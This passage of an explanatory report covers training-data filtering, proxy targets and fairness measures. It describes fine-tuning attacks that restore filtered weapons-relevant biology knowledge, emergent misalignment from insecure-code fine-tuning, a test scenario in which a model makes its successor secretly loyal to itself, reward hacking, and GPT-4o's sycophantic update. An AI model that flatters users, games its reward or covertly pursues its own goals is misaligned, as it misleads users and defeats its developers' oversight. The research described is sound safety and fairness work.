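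The team then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One was trained on unfiltered text. For a "strong filter" model, the team removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. For a "weak filter" model, they filtered the main stage in the same way, but in the final stage they removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also rejected, which was 4.96 per cent of the documents in that stage. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of the documents flagged in the final stage as harmless.

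O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not secret. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the ordinary version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

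O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They acknowledge that their filter, which discards one document in twelve, may have other effects. A few standard benchmarks would not show, for example, whether a model had become worse at explaining a vaccine to a worried parent.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. After the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, they still had less of the knowledge than the unfiltered model. They resisted more than ten times as well as the best methods that work on a finished model. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, which is one of those methods, but had no effect on the filtered models. The protection is still modest in absolute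 terms, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run 20,000. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the text would be harder, because the public collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering has a more basic limit, because a model can use information that someone gives it later. In one test, another language model wrote 1,000 questions meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but easy after reading the summary of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included that summary. Circuit breaking interfered with this ability, so the two methods complement each other, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

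Filtering the training data protects less when the model is connected to a search engine, because it can look up the knowledge that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could search for it without a model, so the marginal risk (what the model adds to what people could already do) is small. This argument is reasonable for the small models in their experiment, but weaker for a much more capable model, which might understand and combine what it finds better than a novice could.

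Filtering worked for biology but had failed for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because filtering can limit what a model knows more easily than how it tends to act. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily work the facts out. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. This explanation is a hypothesis that fits a handful of experiments on fairly small models.

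### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies even when the examples contain nothing offensive. In work later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several language models on answers that contained code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models learned to write insecure code and also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for writing code.

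Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. Here, the misalignment was much broader than anything in the training examples.

Betley and colleagues also ran two comparisons. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code also did not have the effect when the examples presented the code as educational, as if someone had asked for flawed code to use in teaching. The second comparison is more interesting because it kept the flaws and changed only the apparent reason for them.

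A likely explanation is that an example teaches a model more than the text of the answer. A programmer who slips a security hole into a stranger's software is careless or malicious, while one who writes the same hole for a class on security is doing what the teacher asked. A model that learns to imitate the first programmer may also learn that programmer's other traits. The comparison is consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

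A blocklist would find no bad words in examples of insecure code, and a toxicity classifier would probably pass them all. Suppose a software company fine-tunes a model on its own old code to teach it the house style. If that code is full of security holes, the model might also behave badly in tasks other than coding, which is called emergent misalignment. The company could perhaps prevent this by changing the instructions that go with the examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) lists "inoculation prompting" among the best current defences. This means telling the model during training that the user wants the bad behaviour in this case, so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere. The paper also cites follow-up studies that found emergent misalignment in realistic training conditions, so it is not just a product of an artificial dataset.

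### Stories about AI in the training text

Web text contains a lot of material about AI, from films about murderous computers to research papers on how models might deceive their makers. Tice and colleagues asked whether training on this material makes a model more likely to behave like the AI it describes. They used the same kind of 6.9-billion-parameter model as O'Brien and colleagues, and built their baseline from that earlier project's unfiltered model.

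One study compared four models. The first trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. The third and fourth trained on ordinary web text plus millions of documents written by other language models, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These were news articles, stories, lectures and research papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents, while in the fourth's they behaved well and explained why.

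The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The researchers held out the rest to test whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents had not described.

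| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to the other situations. Adding bad examples caused little harm, and that harm did not carry over. Each question had two options, so random guessing would produce the misaligned choice half the time. The baseline made that choice 45 per cent of the time and the model given extra bad examples made it 51 per cent of the time, both close to chance. The evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models dangerous is therefore much weaker than the evidence that good examples improve their answers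 on this test.

After this first stage of training, companies train models further on conversations and people's preferences before releasing them, which might remove the effect. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on good examples made it 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the baseline. This fits the suggestion from the toxicity experiments that a model may be easier to correct if it has already been trained on examples of the behaviour, but would be odd if bad examples simply made models worse.

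Developers would not need to retrain a model from scratch to use this method. Adding the good documents only in the last 1 per cent of training reduced misaligned choices to 15.2 per cent after further training, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents were included throughout. However, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

It is unclear whether these results would hold in a deployed system. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over hours of work with real tools, and a small model may have learned which option sounds like its training documents without becoming less likely to do harm. The models are also far smaller than commercial models. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the team trained each version only once and could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

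Tice and colleagues also found that good examples in early training did not protect a model against emergent misalignment. A deployer could therefore still make a carefully trained model misaligned by fine-tuning it on the wrong data.

### One filter, different users

C4's blocklist began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. It is sensible for that purpose, since a missing suggestion only means the user types a few more letters. But using the same list to filter training data removed medical pages and arguments about marriage law, which makes the model less useful to anyone who needs it to understand those subjects. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text at all, because whether a word is offensive depends on who says it and to whom. A family that wants a homework helper free of obscenity would want different things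 from the filter than a sexual-health charity that wants a chatbot for teenagers.

Adding data can also set people's interests against each other. Photographs of more dark-skinned women might make a face-recognition program more accurate for them, but someone has to collect those photographs. Raji and colleagues point to an IBM dataset, made to increase the diversity of faces, that used pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without the consent of the people in them. They also argue that better accuracy does not always benefit the group concerned. A program that sorts faces into male and female can harm transgender people whether it is right or wrong, and the police may use an improved face search mostly on the communities they already watch most closely. Collecting images with consent is possible but expensive. Xiang and colleagues spent about $308,500 collecting 28,703 images, or $10.75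 each, plus around $450,000 in fixed costs. Only about 10,000 of those images went into the finished test set, while the larger of Albiero and colleagues' two training collections had 5.8 million.

A public-health laboratory may need the same text on hazardous biology that a developer removes from training data to keep it from potential attackers. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the developer train the model without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it has reason to trust. The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information someone gives it later, and this proposal uses that ability to control who gets access. The control works only while the developer runs the system, because once the model's parameters are public, anyone who has the documents can supply them.

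## What happens when a model is trained or judged on the wrong measure?

What a model learns depends on its training examples and on the target the developer chooses, which can be a quantity to predict or a signal to increase. Datasets rarely record what people care about, such as who is ill or which answer is helpful, so developers use proxies like medical bills or thumbs-up ratings.

Some proxies are misleading before anyone trains a model on them, while others become misleading only when someone tries to maximise them. The second problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a goal.

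### An accurate prediction can be unfair

Suppose a hospital offers extra nursing care to patients whose predicted medical costs for the next year reach $50,000. Two groups of patients are equally ill, but the first receives $10,000 of care a year for each chronic condition and the second receives $7,000, perhaps because its clinics are further away. A patient in the first group qualifies with five conditions, but a patient in the second needs eight, because seven would cost only $49,000.

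The model could predict every bill to the dollar and still treat the second group unfairly. Training it on more records would not help, because their bills would be unequal in the same way. Lowering the cut-off to $35,000 would admit the second group at five conditions, but it would also admit the first group at four. To remove the gap, the hospital could rank patients by their number of conditions instead.

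*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial algorithm that was widely used by US health systems to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

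The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their health records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

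At the cut-off for the top 3 per cent, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy for illness, since people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. That would tend to hide illness among Black patients, so the true gap may be larger. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

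The algorithm did not use race as an input. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. They had lower spending on surgery and specialists, but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes other than a lack of coverage, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, patients' distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

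To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The widely quoted 46.5 per cent describes an ideal case, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available when a model makes its predictions.

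### Retraining on other targets

Training new models is a fairer test of what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of their data, again leaving out race and changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest in the remaining third.

| Target | Black share of top-ranked patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
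|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing only the target nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, which is unusually clear evidence that the target caused the difference. A buyer who compared the models only on how well they found expensive patients would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

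The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the fault. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2 per cent if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

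Developers can also change the inputs, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to study the effect of that choice. The invented example shows why the inputs might matter. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the model's only input is the number of conditions. Its best prediction is then $8,500 per condition for everyone, and both groups qualify at six conditions. If the developer adds each patient's past bills, the cost predictions become more accurate, but the unfair gap returns.

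Predicting cost made some sense, because care-management programmes exist partly to save money and most of the industry judged its tools by how well they predicted spending. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) points out that insurers need cost projections to set prices and reserves, but that predicted spending alone may be a poor way to find people who would benefit from more care. Predicting illness instead would still rely on a proxy, because the hospital wants to find the patients whom extra care would help most, and some very sick patients may gain little from it.

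### What has changed since 2019

The Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026) records a February 2024 hearing at which Obermeyer described the aftermath. The committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, said the algorithm was made by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. Obermeyer had worked unpaid with the company to rebuild the algorithm, but he did not know whether it was now selling the new version or the old one. He believed that tools that predict cost were still used to make decisions about care, mainly because no company had publicly disavowed them. That is not proof, but hospitals and patients had no easy way to check. He asked Congress to make developers say plainly when an algorithm predicts cost, instead of calling the result "risk" or "need".

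Since January 2025, certified health-record software in the US has had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool it offers, including the tool's intended use, training data and performance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, a federal rule from October 2026 ends this duty on December 28. Officials argued that clinicians rarely opened the information. Nonalgorithmic replies that its main readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety, who will now have to demand the same facts in their contracts.

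A separate rule still forbids health providers from discriminating through such tools. Its text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or similar traits. The algorithm in the 2019 study used age and sex, so this duty would cover it. But a hospital would not find the fault by checking for sensitive inputs, because the fault was in what the algorithm was trained to predict.

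### Why maximising a proxy can ruin it

The cost algorithm only predicted other people's bills, but a language model writes the answers that are scored, so training can steer it towards answers that score well for bad reasons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, explains that developers cannot directly measure what they want, so they train on a proxy reward built from people's ratings, other models' ratings or automatic checks. Early in training, answers that earn high rewards tend to be good. Further training moves the model towards kinds of answers that were rare when the developers built the reward, and superficial features begin to determine the score.

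*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a worked example in which a model can give three answers to a question. The reward is based 60 per cent on the answer's true quality and 40 per cent on an irrelevant feature, such as how flattering the answer is.

| Answer | How often the model gives it before training | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
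| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The worst answer, C, has the highest reward, but it is so rare among the model's original answers that the correlation between reward and quality is still about 0.88. A developer who checked this correlation would think the reward an excellent proxy for quality. If training then maximizes the reward, the model gives answer C every time, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

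The damage from optimising the wrong measure depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares a true goal, *G*, with a measured objective, *M*, which differs from *G* by an error, ξ. In the simplest case, *M* = *G* + ξ. If very large values of *G* are more common than very large values of ξ, the highest scores mostly reflect real quality, and raising *M* remains useful. As large values of ξ become relatively more common, the highest scores come increasingly from error, and more optimisation achieves nothing or, in the worst case, lowers *G*.

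Experiments have shown that optimising for the wrong measure can fail to improve a model's answers or make them worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), summarised in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually make answers worse according to a better reward model. This happened even without retraining, when the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score.

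### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, its answers validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights affect the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update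 together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company chose to go ahead because users seemed to like the update. It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

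Willison (2025), a software developer who discussed OpenAI's account on his blog, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B tests over its testers. OpenAI says A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it was judging the update partly by the same kind of signal it had used in training. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would tend to do well on such tests.

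OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, and OpenAI's account does not compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the change in behaviour came from the ratings. The episode is still good evidence that users' ratings can be good while a model's behaviour gets worse. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly even when its A/B results are good.

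### Engagement and savings as targets

The usage patterns in OpenAI's tests are a form of engagement, a broad term for how often people return to a product, how long they stay and what they click. Engagement is a convenient target because companies can record it without asking users anything, but it is ambiguous. A long conversation with a chatbot may mean that it is helping someone with a hard problem, or that it has failed to answer and the person keeps trying. In a social media feed, a post that makes people angry enough to reply can earn as many comments as one that helps them, so training the feed to maximise comments does not inherently favour the helpful post.

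More engagement is not always a bad sign. In the Turkish tutoring experiment, students sent more messages to the safer tutor, which gave hints, than to the plain chat. But if lonely people send more messages to a companion chatbot, they might be seeing less of their friends. To find out, a company would have to track the same people's engagement and well-being over time. The harm also depends on what people use the product for. Flattery about a poem does little damage, but OpenAI acknowledges that many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been one of its main concerns.

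Payment can create a similar problem. In a pilot scheme in six US states, Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the companies supplying the AI earn part of their fee from the savings on denied requests. A denial saves money whether or not the patient needed the treatment, so Medicare could not judge from savings alone whether a denial was correct. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. This does not prove that the fee affected the AI's decisions, since a cautious system might pass any doubtful case to a person.

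### How to choose and audit a proxy

The main reply to these criticisms is that developers cannot avoid proxies. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) accepts that this is often true and gives the example of a company that wants to hire good employees. The company cannot measure "employee quality" directly, so it trains a model to predict performance-review scores and then tests the model's fairness against the same scores. If managers' reviews are biased, the test will not reveal the bias. Even a count of clinicians' errors, as in the Kenyan trials, is a proxy for how patients fare. But some proxies are much better than others, as the three retrained hospital models showed.

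*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) recommends starting with the decision that the model will inform. The organisation writes down the ideal target, which is what the decision-maker needs to know, and then finds out which variable the model actually predicts, which can take some persistence. In the playbook's example, a health system's staff describe a tool as a "risk engine", and the organisation learns only from the developer's promotional material that it predicts next year's costs. If the two targets differ, the organisation should look for groups in which the gap is larger, and then retrain the model on something closer to the ideal target or stop using it.

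Routine accuracy checks cannot replace this step. They can reveal when a device measures the right quantity but does so inaccurately for some people, as with the pulse oximeters that misjudge blood oxygen in Black patients. The cost algorithm would have passed these checks, because it predicted costs accurately for both groups. In the *Playbook* team's work with dozens of organisations, a wrong target was a far more common cause of bias than unrepresentative data.

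An audit therefore needs a measure that does not share the proxy's faults. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, sets three conditions for a measure of patients' need:

- It must not be calculated from the model's target or from the data used to build that target.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need and not of how much care people receive.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

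For the hospital algorithm, blood-sugar readings would probably meet these conditions for patients with diabetes, but bills would not. *RISED* then checks how closely the model's ranking of patients matches their ranking by need, and whether the model scores any group too high or too low for its need. If the results differ between two reasonable measures of need, the hospital should look for a better measure before relying on either.

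Such an audit can require fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets using records from only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available. But a method like this can compare only the targets that somebody has proposed.

*The Fragility of Fairness* recommends sensitivity analysis when no independent measure exists. This means calculating how the result would change if the proxy were wrong by different amounts. Suppose the hospital in the invented example does not know how much less care the second group receives. At $9,000 per condition, patients in that group would qualify with six conditions, at $8,000 with seven and at $7,000 with eight. The hospital could then decide whether even the smallest gap was acceptable.

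Developers of language models often use another model as a judge, and its scores are also a proxy. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) reports a simulation in which the judge systematically overrated answers, and choosing between systems by its scores alone never identified the best one. Having people check some of the answers corrected this, and concentrating the checks where they were most informative cut the cost by about 10 per cent compared with checking at a fixed rate. The checked answers were then not a random sample, so the calculation had to give more weight to the kinds of answer that people checked less often.

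An audit measure is also most useful if developers keep it out of training. For example, if OpenAI added its new sycophancy test to the reward, a future model might learn to pass it while flattering users in ways the test did not cover.

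## How do thresholds and fairness measures decide who bears a model's errors?

Even a model trained on a well-chosen target needs a threshold, and moving the threshold changes how many people the model wrongly flags and how many it misses.

The software that UK police use to search for faces shows how large the effect can be. Officers submit a photograph of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. It gives each comparison a match score and returns the images that score above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software on a smaller collection of about 180,000 images. The Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who were not.

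| Threshold | Person in the collection: search found them | Person not in the collection: search returned a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Every row uses the same software, photographs and scores. At the strictest threshold, the software missed about one in twelve of the people it should have found, but no search for an absent person returned a stranger. At the loosest threshold, it missed almost nobody, but a third of the searches for an absent person returned at least one stranger.

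### What false alarms and misses cost

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a given condition whom a model flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The middle column of the table is a TPR, and the last column is a kind of FPR that counts searches instead of people.

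The table omits precision because it also depends on the base rate, here the share of searches where the person is in the collection. Suppose police run 1,000 searches at a threshold of 0.80. If 900 are for people in the collection, about 891 find the right person and 3 return only strangers. If only 100 are for people in the collection, 99 find the right person and 24 return only strangers, so about one result in five is wrong.

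The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let q be the probability that a person has the condition, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, because the alarm may be false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a hospital's alarm estimates the probability that a patient will fall. If an unnecessary visit from a nurse costs £10 and a missed fall costs £190, the nurse should go whenever that probability is above 10/(10 + 190), or 5 per cent. If a court thinks that jailing someone who would not have offended is nine times as bad as releasing someone who then offends, it should jail people only when their probability of offending is above 90 per cent.

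The rule works only if the scores are real probabilities, so that about 20 per cent of the people who score 20 per cent have the condition. A face-match score is not a probability, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that two photographs have an 80 per cent chance of showing the same person. The rule also assumes that acting prevents the harm. If half the patients who would have fallen still fell after a nurse came, the hospital's threshold would nearly double, to about 10 per cent.

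Adding up the harms from a model's errors also hides who bears them. When police search a database for a face, a false match harms an innocent person, while a miss harms the victim and the police. A police force that counted only the harm to itself would choose a looser threshold than the people in its database would want.

### Why fairness measures conflict

It seems reasonable to ask that a model's errors fall equally on different groups, but there are several ways to measure that. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) connects three of the measures in one equation, where p is a group's base rate:

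FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN have the condition, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision false ones, so the number of false flags is TPR × pN × (1 − precision) / precision. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the condition gives the FPR.

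Suppose a model predicts who will commit another crime in two groups of 1,000 people, with the same precision and true positive rate in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (TPR of 70%) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (precision of 70%) | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 13% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm in group A as in group B. The developer could equalize the FPRs only by letting precision or the TPR differ between the groups. The exceptions are groups with equal base rates, a model that never raises a false alarm, and a model that flags no reoffenders. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a related result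 for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). People often call these findings the impossibility result.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The research grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

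| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, and white defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black ones to have gone unflagged. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, relied on the last row and replied that a high score meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

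Both sides had the numbers right. Precision matters to a judge who has a score on the desk and wants to know what it means. The FPR matters more to a defendant who would not have reoffended and wants to know the chance of a false alarm. (What that false alarm costs also depends on how judges respond to the scores.)

Unequal base rates account for only part of the gap. COMPAS flagged 72 per cent of Black reoffenders but only 52 per cent of white ones. If the true positive rate (TPR) for white defendants were also 72 per cent, and their base rate and precision stayed the same, the equation would give them a false positive rate (FPR) of about 32 per cent. The difference in TPR is therefore associated with roughly 9 of the 22 points between the two groups' FPRs.

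The base rates are also open to dispute, because a new charge is a proxy for a new crime. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will catch a larger share of the offences there, and the recorded base rates will exaggerate the real difference between groups. The equation still holds for the recorded figures, but equal precision on those figures would not show that high-scoring people in each group were equally likely to commit new crimes.

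### Replies to the impossibility result

The conflict is smaller when the model is more accurate. If precision and the TPR were both 95 per cent in the two invented groups, the FPRs would be 5 and 2 per cent, not 30 and 13. Many people could accept a gap of three points. But COMPAS, the model that started the argument, was nowhere near that accurate, so this point does little to settle the dispute over it.

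Some philosophers deny that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) imagines two rooms, each with 20 people who hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads. In the first room, ten coins have a 90 per cent chance of heads and ten have a 10 per cent chance. In the second, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. Someone who predicts heads whenever the chance is above half treats every coin alike. The rooms have the same base rate, with about ten coins landing tails in each, but the predictor wrongly calls heads on about one of those ten in the first room and four in the second.

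This is a good argument about coins, but a person's risk score depends on what the developer knows about them. If a developer has poor data on one group, that group's scores will bunch in the middle like those in the second room, which may cause more false alarms for its innocent members. Better data could reduce the gap. Unequal FPRs therefore do not prove that a model is unfair, but they are a good reason to find out why the scores differ.

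A deployer could also equalise false positive rates by giving each group its own threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to this in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), because two people with the same risk would then get different treatment. Discrimination law may also forbid separate thresholds. And if errors are equally harmful in both groups, the cost rule gives both the same threshold, so setting different ones would give at least one group the wrong threshold.

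Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, proposes looking beyond the prediction to the decision it informs. Suppose a court uses a model to predict who will miss a hearing. If the court jails the people flagged, a false alarm jails someone who would have attended. If it sends them a text message and a bus ticket instead, a false alarm does almost no harm. The false positive rates are as unequal as before, but the inequality does far less harm. This approach seems the most useful one where the deployer can change the response, though some courts will still have to decide whom to jail.

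### Error rates in UK police face search

Base rates cannot explain the differences in false matches between groups that the National Physical Laboratory found in police face search. The laboratory measured false matches only in searches for people who were not in the image collection, and the collection had about equal numbers of images from each group.

| | Found at 0.90 | Stranger returned at 0.80 | Stranger returned at 0.70 |
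|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

These searches used 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, so the figures for each group are fairly rough. The standard error for Black women at the 0.80 threshold implies a true rate of about 5 to 15 per cent. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. That ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two rates, because the figure for white women probably comes from a single false match in about 800 searches.

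The ratio can also mislead anyone choosing a threshold. Loosening the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cuts the ratio between the false match rates of Black and white women from about 100 to about 5, but the gap between those rates grows from 10 percentage points to 57. An official who looked only at the ratio would think the looser threshold was fairer, although it produces far more false matches for everyone.

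At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches for any group, but it missed people in some groups more often than others. It found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and 87 per cent of Black people. A miss may help a suspect, but it is bad for the victim, and police also use the tool to identify missing and dead people.

A false match directly affects someone in the custody database who looks like the unknown person in the photograph and is usually of the same sex and ethnicity. Who is wrongly matched therefore depends partly on whom the police search for. The Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as those arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1 per cent of arrests but 9 per cent of false best matches. Asian men made up 7 per cent of arrests and 27 per cent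 of false best matches, while white men made up 69 per cent of arrests and 29 per cent of false best matches.

These rates may not hold in real police work. The test photographs were mostly clear, whereas security cameras often produce poor ones. The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

### A stricter threshold that lasted a month

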